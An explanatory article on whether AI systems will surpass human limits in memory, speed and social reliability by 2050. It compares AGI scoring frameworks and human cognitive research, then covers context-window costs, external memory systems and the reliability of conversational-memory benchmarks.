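# Will AI exceed human limits in memory, speed and social reliability by 2050?

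## What would count as exceeding human limits?

Human limits on memory, speed and social reliability are the bounds on how much a person can retain, how fast a person can think and talk, and how consistently a person behaves well in conversation. Conversational artificial intelligence (AI) systems have different limits. Most run on language models, which developers train to predict text and which can then converse and carry out tasks. Whether such systems will exceed today's human limits by 2050 depends heavily on how one reads the question. On a loose reading, machines passed some of the limits decades ago, because a cheap disk can store more text than anyone could memorise and return it word for word years later. No system built so far would meet a strict reading, which requires a single system to deal with people face to face over many years at least as well as the best human does.

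### Which human?

The lowest standard is the typical adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to test whether an AI system meets it. Testers give the same tasks, instructions and tools to the system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then calculate what share of the people the system outperforms. A system above the median matches at least half of the sample.

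Small changes in how testers define human performance make a large difference to the score a model must beat. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation puts the average individual at 60% and a panel of people at 100%. A model that scored 80% would beat the average individual but not the panel.

A harder standard is the best human's performance. Burnell and colleagues stop at the 99th percentile because the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is difficult to quantify. They add that even a representative sample will probably miss the full range of human ability. An earlier Google DeepMind scheme, Levels of AGI, reserved its top level for systems that outperform everyone. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary.) *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI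 definitions, finds that the scheme's mapping from human percentiles to levels is still unresolved.

The third standard is a limit that no human can pass. Someone who read 250 words a minute, sixteen hours a day, for eighty years would read about seven billion words, and no training could raise that to seven trillion. For speed and quantity of memory, the choice between the three standards may hardly matter, since a machine a thousand times faster than the typical adult is also faster than the fastest adult. The choice matters a great deal for conversation, where nobody has worked out what the human maximum would be.

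### How a language model works

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict how a text continues. The text is split into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, compares its prediction for each next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the real one more probable. Further training on examples and feedback makes the model answer questions and follow instructions. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. To produce a reply, the system calculates a probability for each possible next token, selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

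A model in use can therefore draw on what training left in its weights and on its context window. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, including the user's messages, the replies so far and any documents supplied. A window of one million tokens holds roughly 750,000 English words. Once a passage drops out of the window, the model has no trace of it. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only during training or within the context, whereas a robust system would keep acquiring knowledge and skills and retain them. Developers partly make up for this with external memory, which is software that saves notes or records outside the model and puts them back into the window when they seem relevant.

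Speed also comes in two kinds. Throughput is the amount of text a system reads or writes per second. Latency is the delay between the end of a person's turn and the start of the reply. A model with very high throughput can still leave an awkward silence, especially if it first writes out a long chain of reasoning. Because some of the delay comes from hardware and network connections rather than thinking, Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their list of ten cognitive faculties, but they recommend that testers measure it everywhere.

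### Averages, tools and settings

An average can hide the failures that matter most in a conversation. If a system replies acceptably 99 times in 100 and its failures are independent, its chance of getting through 100 replies without a lapse is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. At 99.99% per reply, the chance is 99%. Both systems would look excellent on a test that reported the average. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can produce wildly different results when testers repeat a task, particularly a complex one with several steps. People have lapses too, so a fair test would compare how often people and AI fail seriously in the same kind of conversation.

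Whether to count a system's tools is more contentious. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts and nobody uses the bare model. They concede that this is a little like concluding that a person has become more intelligent on being handed a calculator, and that a test of historical knowledge stops measuring memory once the system can search the internet. Their remedy is to let the human participants use the same tools. A system with a database easily beats an unaided person at storage, but a person with a phone has a database too, so the memory comparison becomes whether either of them brings up the right item at the right moment.

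Social reliability also depends on the setting. Text conversation allows pauses and hides faces. Voice adds timing, interruption and tone, and meeting in person adds gesture, gaze and a body. A system might be more dependable than most people in writing but much less dependable than them in person. Success in separate settings, or by separate specialised systems, also doesn't guarantee that any single system combines these abilities.

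### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to score AI against a human standard. It defines AGI as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and 100% means AGI. The abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built over decades by looking at which test scores rise and fall together. A full score represents someone who has mastered everything tested. A university degree doesn't guarantee that, so the bar is higher than "well-educated" suggests.

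The authors scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Four of the ten abilities bear directly on memory and speed.

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | What lies behind the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | Full marks for text from both models; GPT-5 gained a little on images and on combining media, and nothing on sound |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | Nothing for lasting associations, the gist of stories or exact wording |
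| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | 4 of 6 for producing ideas and words fluently; 0 of 4 for avoiding hallucinations, false statements presented as fact |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | Credit for reading, writing and arithmetic; none for seven other tests, including reaction time |
| All ten abilities | 27% | 57% | |

The total more than doubled in two years, but these four rows contributed only 2 of the 30 additional points. GPT-5 scored 11 of the 40 available points on memory and speed and 46 of 60 on everything else, which includes mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

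The individual scores can also be misleading. GPT-5 scored 4% in working memory because it earned every point available for text but lost the rest on pictures and sound, so the score does not show that it can hold less in mind than a person. Its better handling of long documents earned points under reading instead. Its speed score was low for a similar reason. Several of the tests require images, audio or a mouse pointer, which GPT-5 processed slowly and GPT-4 could not process at all.

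The zero for long-term storage is the most telling result. The tasks are ordinary, such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day or summarising the end of a novel draft from yesterday. A model with good external memory could do some of them, but Hendrycks and colleagues, unlike the DeepMind group, call long context windows and internet search "capability contortions", workarounds that use a strength to cover for a weakness. They argue, partly on practical grounds, that filling the window takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Better engineering could solve these problems. If a system with notes recalled everything it should over several years, a user would have little reason to care that the weights had never changed. The argument is stronger for skills, which are hard to write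 down as notes.

The framework covers little of the social part of the question. It does not treat social ability as a separate category. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and believe, accounts for 2% of the total score, and GPT-5 received the full 2%. Empathy and the reading of facial expressions fall under other categories. No score measures whether a model behaves dependably over a long conversation.

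The paper acknowledges that equal weights are a choice, and other weights could be just as reasonable. If long-term storage counted double, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 52%; if storage were left out, the score would rise to 63%. Adding the scores together at all is a more awkward problem. The paper compares a mind to an engine held back by its weakest components. If that is right, a sum is a poor summary, because a high score in mathematics cannot make up for a missing memory. The paper accepts that a system with 90% overall and zero for storage would suffer from a form of "amnesia", so it recommends publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

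Another objection is that Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory rests on patterns in human scores, which language models may not share. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that across four benchmarks, a single underlying dimension accounted for 92% of the variation between models in 2023–2024, but only 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. If one change of technique can alter how abilities correlate that much, a test that isolates an ability in people may measure something else in a machine. The same paper describes a case in which models' scores on human psychological questionnaires did not predict how they ranked on matching practical tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. This objection weakens the labels more than the observations, since GPT-5 could not recall the previous day's conversation whether or not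 "long-term storage" is a single ability in a machine.

The scores are also becoming outdated. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can grade a newer model, because the framework describes tasks and lets graders choose the test items, but different graders may therefore reach different totals. Adam Khoja, a co-author, has based a forecast on the framework.

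### Five levels from the OECD

In June 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) released a different measure, the AI Capability Indicators, which cover nine domains with five levels each. Level 1 describes problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 describes full human ability. Where no formal tests exist, experts use their judgement. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the state of the art in November 2024. A system reaches a level only if it shows most of what that level describes "consistently and reliably", so the indicators are stricter about reliability than a test that reports averages.

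The experts gave language level 3, though only just. Language models produced correct meaning across many subjects, but hallucination, weak analytical reasoning and the inability to learn as they went held them back. Knowledge, learning and memory also got level 3, which describes systems that generalise from huge datasets but cannot learn in real time. To reach level 4, they would have to learn step by step from interaction with the world.

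The OECD experts rated AI at level 2 for social interaction, reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-4o had strong social memory but no body, no sense of identity and little social perception. In their view, full human social interaction happens over time between embodied individuals, and their examples for level 4 include catching a waiter's eye and deciding when to interrupt a group. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude physical abilities. Because the two scales measure different things, a text-only system could do very well on the Hendrycks social items without moving up the OECD's scale.

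These levels are even worse than the percentages at measuring how close AI is to human ability. Level 3 of 5 does not mean 60% of the way to a human. The experts put past achievements at the bottom of each scale and unsolved problems at the top, so current systems were bound to land in the middle. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. The top level sometimes requires more than any person can do. Level 5 in social interaction includes "unlimited, adaptive social memory", and level 5 in language includes the ability to learn any language on the fly from a small amount of data. A system could fall short of both and still be better than every human at social interaction and language.

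The ratings cover only the earliest models that reason at length before answering, such as the preview of OpenAI's o1, which the experts still found too brittle at solving problems. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a post by the team behind the indicators, the next edition would rate more advanced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, with an update due in early 2026. In July 2026, the OECD page introducing the indicators still showed the beta version, which rated AI at level 2 or 3 on every indicator.

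### Measuring past the human mark

Both measures stop at or near human level, so they show a shortfall better than an excess. A model earns the same single point for reading speed whether it reads as fast as a quick adult or a thousand times faster. Percentiles have the same ceiling, because a system that outperforms everyone in the sample cannot score any higher. The OECD distinguishes between quantitatively superhuman performance, where AI does what people do but faster, more accurately or with more data, and qualitatively superhuman performance, which lies outside the human repertoire. It leaves the second kind to possible future extensions of its scales. Memory and speed mostly involve the first kind, which can be measured in units that continue past the human value, such as words recalled after a week or milliseconds before a reply, with human results marked for comparison.

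Social reliability has no ready-made unit of measurement. One candidate is the number of serious failures per thousand conversations, if judges could agree on what counts as a serious failure. Asking users is not enough because, as the OECD's experts point out, people tend to believe that an AI system is responding to them socially even when it is not. Relatively few existing tests deal with the full complexity of social interaction.

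## What are the human limits today?

Psychologists have measured human memory since the 1880s, and there are good figures for both memory and speed to compare with a machine's. There are fewer figures for social accuracy, and most come from laboratory tasks that only partly resemble conversation. In nearly all of these studies, people worked without notes or a phone, so some of the limits look firmer than they are in daily life.

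### Holding a few things in mind

Working memory holds what a person is thinking about, such as a phone number they are about to dial. George Miller suggested in 1956 that it has room for about seven items. Nelson Cowan later put the figure at about four chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that the person understands as a single unit. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks.

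The two numbers differ mainly because people can remember more by silently repeating items and grouping them. Cowan's limit of four, give or take one, applies when grouping and long-term memory have little influence. Chen and Cowan also stopped people from rehearsing silently. According to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people in that experiment recalled about three chunks, regardless of the list's length or whether each chunk was one word or a well-learned pair. When rehearsal is allowed, the span depends on the material: about eight digits, six concrete words, four or five colours, or one or two shaded cubes.

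Researchers still dispute whether the brain's short-term memory limit is a number of chunks. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes experiments where recall got worse as the number of items rose, even though the number of chunks stayed the same. The best-fitting model had to allow large chunks to break apart and others to be held in long-term memory. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* explains that other researchers think the limited resource is attention. All of them put the limit at a small number. Expertise lets people fit more into each chunk, and writing things down avoids the limit altogether.

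### Forgetting

The forgetting curve comes from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who tested only himself. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) repeated the experiment with one subject, Dros, who was 22. He learned lists of 104 nonsense syllables, in rows of thirteen, reciting each row until he got it right once. After a delay he learned the same list again to measure savings, the share of the original effort he no longer needed. Someone who needed 25 repetitions the first time and 20 the second has saved 20%.

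| Delay | Ebbinghaus, 1880 | Dros, 2011–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 37% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 28% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% |
| 2 days | 28% | 23% |
| 6 days | 25% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 4% |

The curves match well until the last row. Dros learned more slowly as the 75 days went on, and correcting for that raises his final figure to about 14%. Two subjects in an earlier German replication saved 26% and 20% after 31 days, so Dros may have forgotten more than most.

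Savings measure how much faster people relearn a list, not how much of it they recall. Someone who recalls none of the syllables can still relearn the list faster than a new one. Popular accounts often misread these numbers as showing that people forget two thirds of everything within a day. Ebbinghaus also chose the syllables because they had little meaning, and people can remember meaningful events much better over time. In *Decoding episodic autobiographical memory in naturalistic virtual reality*, thirty people experienced thirty events in a virtual world and freely recalled about 54% of them immediately, after a week and after a month. The same people took all three tests, and each act of recall is also practice, so the results probably overstate how well people remember events without practice.

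### What people keep of a conversation

Conversation falls somewhere between nonsense syllables and memorable events in how easy it is to remember. In *Remembering conversation in group settings*, Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) tested sixty young adults in groups of three. Two people chatted for five minutes about music, television or life in Nashville while the third played computer chess within earshot, and then they swapped roles. After showing them a 20-minute film about astrophysics, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to write down each conversation word for word, including who said what. The researchers divided the conversations into ideas of four or five words and gave credit for recalling the gist.

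People recalled 30% of the ideas they had voiced in a short chat and 23% of their partner's. The chess players recalled 12%. Both speakers remembered only about 12% of the ideas, so two people can leave the same chat with quite different memories of it.

Only about 4% of what they wrote down was false, though, and another 15% was inference or commentary. One woman correctly reported telling her partner that she had never been to a certain restaurant, but wrongly added that she had said she'd heard a lot about it. People in the conversation credited remarks to the right person 96% of the time, compared with 90% for those who only overheard it. These were low-stakes chats between students, recalled after a short delay, so the results are weak evidence of how faithfully a witness remembers a quarrel from last year.

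People forget more of a conversation after longer delays, but recall doesn't fall steadily with delay across studies. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues cite one study in which people recalled 5.6% of their own contributions and 2.6% of their partner's after three or four days, and another in which they recalled 16.7% and 12.7% after a full week. The studies differed in topics and procedures, which evidently affect recall as much as a few days do.

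### A lifetime in megabytes

Thomas Landauer tried to estimate how much an adult knows in total. One could count the brain's connections and guess how much each can store, but much of that hardware may have nothing to do with memory. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, worked from behaviour instead. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes the method. Landauer took experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and then took sensitive tests, often multiple choice, in which even a vague memory would help. He compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, converted the difference into bits, and divided by the time spent studying. (A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.)

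People remembered close to two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that adds up to somewhat more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

The estimate leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, and Merkle thinks it is good only to within a factor of ten. It measures what people end up retaining, not how much the brain could hold, as Landauer indicated in the title of a follow-up, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

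### The gap between turns

In ordinary conversation, a reply usually begins about a fifth of a second after the other person stops speaking. To test whether this holds across cultures, Tanya Stivers and colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in video recordings of natural conversation in ten languages, some from small indigenous communities (*Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, 2009). The average gap was 208 milliseconds, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Japanese speakers were the quickest at 7 milliseconds and Danish speakers the slowest at 469.

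The average varies between samples. *Human turn-taking development* cites a more recent study of 24 languages that found a mean of 59 milliseconds. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that answers to questions in Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language, took 750 milliseconds on average, although that figure comes from only 62 exchanges.

A gap of 200 milliseconds between turns leaves almost no time to think. The fastest human reactions take 100 to 200 milliseconds. According to *Breathing for answering*, people need 600 to 1,200 milliseconds to start naming a picture and 1,500 to begin a simple sentence about one. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, conclude that people must predict where the speaker's turn will end and prepare their answer while still listening. The contrast may be smaller than these figures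 suggest. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* notes that laboratory subjects have to produce a content word from scratch, whereas many real turns open with a filler or consist of little more than "mm-hm".

The 200-millisecond gap between turns is therefore a convention that people are very good at keeping. They can and do respond sooner by talking over each other, but always doing so would not make someone a better conversationalist. A short delay can also hint at a no, since Stivers and colleagues found that confirming answers came faster than disconfirming ones.

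### Talking and reading

Languages differ widely in how many syllables their speakers say per second, but much less in how much information they convey per second. Coupé, Oh and colleagues recorded 170 people reading the same 15 short texts in 17 languages for *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019). For each language, they also used written text to estimate how much information a syllable carries once the previous syllable in the word is known. Multiplying that by syllables per second gave an average of 39 bits per second. A syllable carries 4.8 bits in Basque and 8.0 in Vietnamese, and speakers of languages with less information per syllable make up for it by talking faster. The readers had rehearsed, and the researchers cut out every pause longer than 150 milliseconds, so people who have to think of what to say will convey information more slowly.

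Silent reading is faster than speech. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of 190 studies found that adults read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average, and fiction at 260. Most adults read non-fiction at about 175 to 300 words a minute. People who read much faster than that are generally skimming, and they understand less.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that one speed limit underlies all such activities. Their simplest case is a very good typist, who copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Small differences in how hard the typist strikes the keys don't count, because they don't change the text. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes this rate more generally as how much uncertainty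 about a task's outcome a person removes each second.

To test whether slow fingers set the limit, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has about 2 to the power of 65 arrangements, and a record holder took 5.5 seconds to memorise one of them before putting on the blindfold. He therefore absorbed 11.8 bits per second, without having to turn them into a solution. The best memory athletes are in the same range. One memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second, and another memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second. These feats take years of training and tricks such as placing each item along an imagined walk. Trained people can memorise far more than beginners, but none has reached hundreds of bits per second.

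The figure of 10 bits per second is a round number for a wide range of estimates. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits per second for choosing between responses to 28–45 for reading and 30–50 for recognising objects, and it includes Coupé and colleagues' estimate of 39 for speech. Part of the spread comes from differences in how information is counted. By the rule used for typing, speech at 160 words a minute carries 13 bits per second, a third of the figure from Coupé and colleagues, who discount only the predictability between neighbouring syllables within a word. Ordinary people are also slower than the experts in the examples. The New York Times (2024) reports an average typing speed of 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second.

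Some critics object to what the count leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that the total would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals that keep a person upright and walking, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in high bandwidth, objects that a choice between "cat" and "dog" counts as one bit even though the viewer takes in a whole picture and has no idea what will appear next. Zheng and Meister reply that the richness of what people see is partly an illusion, since dinner guests asked to shut their eyes and describe the room can say very little. Their reply addresses what people retain, but the calculated rate depends on how many alternatives the viewer was ready to recognise. An older estimate in *The restless brain* puts conscious awareness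 at up to 100 bits per second, still far below the roughly one billion that Zheng and Meister calculate for the eye's receptors.

If the rate is roughly right, it also limits how much a person can remember. Someone who absorbed 10 bits every second for a hundred years without sleeping would take in about 30 billion bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. That is about thirty times Landauer's estimate, but far less than the 50 terabytes that Zheng and Meister get by counting the brain's connections. They concede that experience might shape the brain through some unconscious process that isn't subject to this limit, though they know of no convincing proposal for one.

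The stricter limit may be that people do all this one thing at a time. A guest at a party can follow one conversation out of many but not two at once, and chess grandmasters examine candidate moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the puzzle would be much smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second. Nobody knows why people can't think in parallel.

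### Reading other people

People are poor at spotting lies. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined 206 studies in which 24,483 judges watched or listened to strangers, without training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truthful statements but only 47% of the lies, because people tend to believe what they hear. In a second analysis, in 2008, Bond and DePaulo found almost no real differences in skill. The standard deviation between people was below one percentage point, so the best human is hardly better at this than the typical one. However, the judges could not check facts, which is how people often catch liars outside the laboratory.

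People are somewhat better at reading feelings. The psychologist William Ickes films two people talking, then has each watch the recording and write down what they were thinking or feeling at particular moments. Each then guesses the other's entries, and independent raters score how close the guesses are. On a scale from 0 to 100%, strangers average about 20% and close friends or spouses about 30 to 35%, so even people who know each other well miss most of what the other is thinking or feeling.

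People also judge the same case differently at different times. In 2012 Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 72 fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that they had judged about seven months before. The examiners repeated 89% of their identifications and 90% of their exclusions, and most of the changed verdicts became "inconclusive". Less constrained judgments vary far more. When Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen had seven software professionals estimate the same tasks twice, weeks apart, the two estimates from the same person differed by 71% on average. Comparable figures for conversation are hard to get, since people tend to notice when someone asks for the same advice twice. Checklists and averages of several judgments reduce this inconsistency, but they don't make a person's unaided judgment more consistent.

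### Dunbar's number

The best-known limit on human social groups, about 150 people, has the weakest support. In the early 1990s the anthropologist Robin Dunbar plotted the group sizes of primates against the relative size of their neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and extended the line to humans. It predicted groups of 148, with a 95% interval from 100 to 231. In 2021 Patrik Lindenfors, Andreas Wartel and Johan Lind repeated the analysis with newer data and methods that account for how closely species are related. One method gave averages of 69 to 109, with 95% intervals of 4 to 520, and the other gave averages of 16 to 42, with 95% intervals of 2 to 336. They concluded that brain size cannot be used to derive a specific limit on human group size.

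Dunbar also cites direct counts. He and Russell Hill found that British households sent Christmas cards to about 154 people on average. This is evidence of how many acquaintances people keep up with, but it doesn't show by itself that the brain sets the number, since time and postage also limit a card list.

| Ability | Human figure | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 3–5 chunks, or about 8 digits | Expertise enlarges the chunks; writing things down removes the limit |
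| Effort saved in relearning syllables after a day | 27–34% (four people) | Meaning and repeated recall |
| Conversation recalled after 20 minutes | 30% of own ideas, 23% of partner's | Notes and recordings |
| Conversation recalled after 3–7 days | 6–17% of own, 3–13% of partner's | Notes and recordings |
| False items in that recall after 20 minutes | About 4% | Having taken part rather than overheard |
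| Knowledge retained over a lifetime | About a billion bits, within a factor of ten | Books and files add to it outside the head |
| Gap before a reply | About 200 ms; language averages mostly 7–469 ms | A convention rather than a ceiling |
| Speech | About 39 bits per second | Little difference between languages |
| Silent reading | About 240 words a minute | Skimming, at a cost in understanding |
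| Conscious behaviour | Around 10 bits per second; 5–50 by task | Practice, but not by orders of magnitude |
| Telling lies from truth | 54% | Checking facts; individual skill hardly varies |
| Inferring thoughts and feelings | 20% for strangers, 30–35% for friends and spouses | Knowing the person |
| Repeating one's own verdict | About 90% for fingerprint examiners | Checklists and averaging |
| Stable relationships | 150, with almost no statistical support as a brain limit | Unknown |

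## How much can AI systems remember?

A language model's weights stay fixed in use, so each new conversation starts from the same point. (Whether a model could learn from its conversations by changing its weights is a separate question.) To answer a question about last month, the system has to give the model the relevant text again. It can load the entire history into the context window, or keep the history in external memory and load only what looks relevant.

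### What a long context costs

Whenever a model predicts a token, a mechanism called attention compares the current position with every earlier token in the window. For this, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers per token: a key, which the comparison uses, and a value, which holds the information to pass on if the comparison finds a match. The keys and values of old tokens do not change, so the system stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the key-value cache. Its size in bytes is

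2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value, and heads are parallel copies of the attention mechanism within a layer.

Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, normally at 2 bytes each. Storing a key and a value for one token therefore takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about a third of a megabyte. The model's full window of 128,000 tokens needs about 42 gigabytes for a single user. A million tokens would need about 328 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights. The same million tokens would fit in about 5 megabytes as plain text.

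Computation grows even faster than memory. To read a history of n tokens, each attention head makes roughly n²/2 comparisons, so ten times as much text requires a hundred times as many comparisons. Engineers have found ways to skip some comparisons and compress the cache. In *Beyond a Million Tokens*, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) credit such methods and changes in training for the growth of context windows from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to a million in several later models and ten million in Meta's Llama 4 Scout. They left Scout out of their experiments because running it took too much computing power.

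A one-million-token window would hold about 47 days of one person's speech, not counting what other people said. This is based on a 2007 study in which the psychologist Matthias Mehl and colleagues estimated from recordings that students spoke about 16,000 words a day. That comes to 5.8 million words a year, or about 7.8 million tokens. Scout's window would hold the whole year, but in a model built like Llama 3.3 the cache would take up about 2.5 terabytes. Stored as text, a year's speech takes up about 35 megabytes, so eighty years of it would fit on a phone.

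People type far less to an assistant than they say aloud. *ConvoMem Benchmark* (Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong, 2025) estimates that an hour of chat a day for four weeks produces 100,000 tokens. At that rate, a million-token context window would hold about nine months of conversation.

### External memory, step by step

Suppose a user mentions in January that she lives in Leeds, and in June that she has moved to Lisbon. A typical memory system handles this in seven steps.

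1. **Record.** The software saves each message with its date and speaker.
2. **Extract.** A language model rewrites the message as a short fact, such as "lives in Leeds".
3. **Index.** Another model turns each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
4. **Retrieve.** When she asks for a good plumber, the system computes an embedding of her question and looks for the closest entries, often with a keyword search alongside.
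5. **Insert.** It copies the best few entries into the context window, next to the question.
6. **Update.** In June it has to notice that Lisbon replaces Leeds, and mark the old entry as out of date.
7. **Delete.** If she asks it to forget her address, it has to remove the entry, the original message and any copies in summaries.

*EvalMem* (2026), a method for tracing wrong answers back to the step that caused them, identified retrieval as the most common cause across seven systems. How well retrieval works depends heavily on how the system searches. *AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026) compared five strategies on conversations where the answer lay many sessions back. Searching embeddings of every past turn put the right turn among the top five results 57% of the time. The other four strategies, which used recent turns, summaries, a graph of people and things, and web search, each succeeded 0.5%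 of the time or less. Cherif used a small model throughout, and the recent-turns method was bound to fail because it had already discarded the answer. The failure of the summaries is more worrying because many products rely on them.

Developers disagree about the extraction step. In *Beyond Memory Construction*, Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026) joined sessions into longer, more tangled conversations and gave them to Mem0, a popular memory system. As the conversations got longer, Mem0 extracted fewer facts and lost more evidence. Extraction also takes a lot of computation. To process 100,000 tokens of conversation, four systems fed their language models 2 to 21 times as many tokens.

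Wang (2026), in *Mnemon*, gives a mathematical reason for keeping the original. If H is the history, M the current message, Y what the reply should convey and φ(H) the extracted version, then

I(Y; M, φ(H)) ≤ I(Y; M, H)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Extraction cannot add information about the answer, and it may remove some, because nobody knows the question yet when it runs. The inequality says nothing about how easy the information is to find, though. Wang's own system keeps the raw messages but adds an index of topics, changing facts and standing instructions that points back to them. On four sets of questions, the index added 2.5 to 6.2 points. Organising the past in advance does seem to help, as long as the original survives.

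Giving a model too much of the stored record can also make its answers worse. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Back to Basics* that most questions in one test needed only a single past session. A model given only that session answered better than one given the top three search results, and it improved further when another model first removed the irrelevant text. Even in the sessions that contained the answer, 18,360 of 29,705 turns shared no words with the answer.

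### When the whole history is good enough

A memory system starts empty for each new user and fills slowly. Pakhomov and colleagues tested whether it needs a search step at first. They generated 75,336 questions about synthetic conversations between an assistant and office workers. The evidence for each answer was in one to six messages. They compared Mem0 with giving Google's Gemini 2.5 models the whole history.

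The simple method, which used the full history, was much more accurate than Mem0. With fewer than 150 past conversations, it answered 70–82% of the hardest multi-message questions correctly, compared with 30–45% for Mem0. The gap was widest when an answer depended on several scattered facts. With six facts to find among 300 conversations, the simple method got 83% right and Mem0 got 25%.

Once the history is long, search is cheaper and faster than giving the model the full history. At 300 conversations, a reply with the full history cost 8 or 9 cents and took 23 seconds, whereas Mem0 took 3–7 seconds and cost as little as a 95th as much. Pakhomov and colleagues recommend the full history for about the first 30 conversations, consider it workable up to 150, and suggest search or a mixture after that. These thresholds will shift as prices fall, and they also depend on the model. Tavakoli and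 colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick did better with a memory system than with the full history even at 100,000 tokens, which fit comfortably in its window.

### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

The most widely used test of conversational memory is LoCoMo, which Adyasha Maharana and colleagues released in 2024. It has ten synthetic dialogues between two people. According to *The Sleeping Agent* (2026), they average about 600 turns and 16,000 tokens over up to 32 sessions, and the test has 1,986 questions. Some questions require recalling a single fact, while others require combining facts, working out dates or drawing on general knowledge. A fifth kind is about things the speakers never mentioned. Many developers leave those out, because a system that has lost the conversation can still score well on them.

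*LongMemEval*, also from 2024, has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. It tests five abilities: extracting information, reasoning across sessions, reasoning about time, keeping up with changed facts, and admitting when the chats don't contain the answer. In the standard version, each question comes with a history of about 106,000 tokens, which would take a person five and a half hours to read. In a longer version, the history is about 1.5 million tokens.

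By autumn 2026 the best systems scored near the maximum on both tests. *MemStrata* (October 2026) reports 95% on the standard LongMemEval and 90.91% on LoCoMo, using a model that runs on a local machine. In September, Wang collected developers' published claims, the highest of which were 94.6% on LongMemEval and 94.7% on LoCoMo using its original answer key.

These claims are hard to compare because developers choose their own answering models and graders. When OmniMemEval re-tested 14 systems under a single protocol, several scores fell by 10 to 40 points. Mem0's developers claim 94.4% on LongMemEval with GPT-5, but OmniMemEval got 56% for Mem0 with a weaker model, and Cai and colleagues got 57% with GPT-5-mini. OmniMemEval may not be independent either, because it appears to come from the makers of MemOS, the system that scored highest in it. MemOS scored 89% on LongMemEval there but 68%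 in Cai and colleagues' test. Different versions and settings may explain some of these gaps, but a buyer could not tell from the published scores which system has the better memory.

LoCoMo also has mistakes in its answer key. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* lists 99 errors that affect scores among 1,540 questions, or 6.4%. One answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, though the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the picture's caption describes only a red sports car. The AI judge also accepted 63% of answers that the auditors deliberately made wrong. With a strict judge, a system with perfect memory would score about 94%, so scores above 90% are weak evidence of which system is better.

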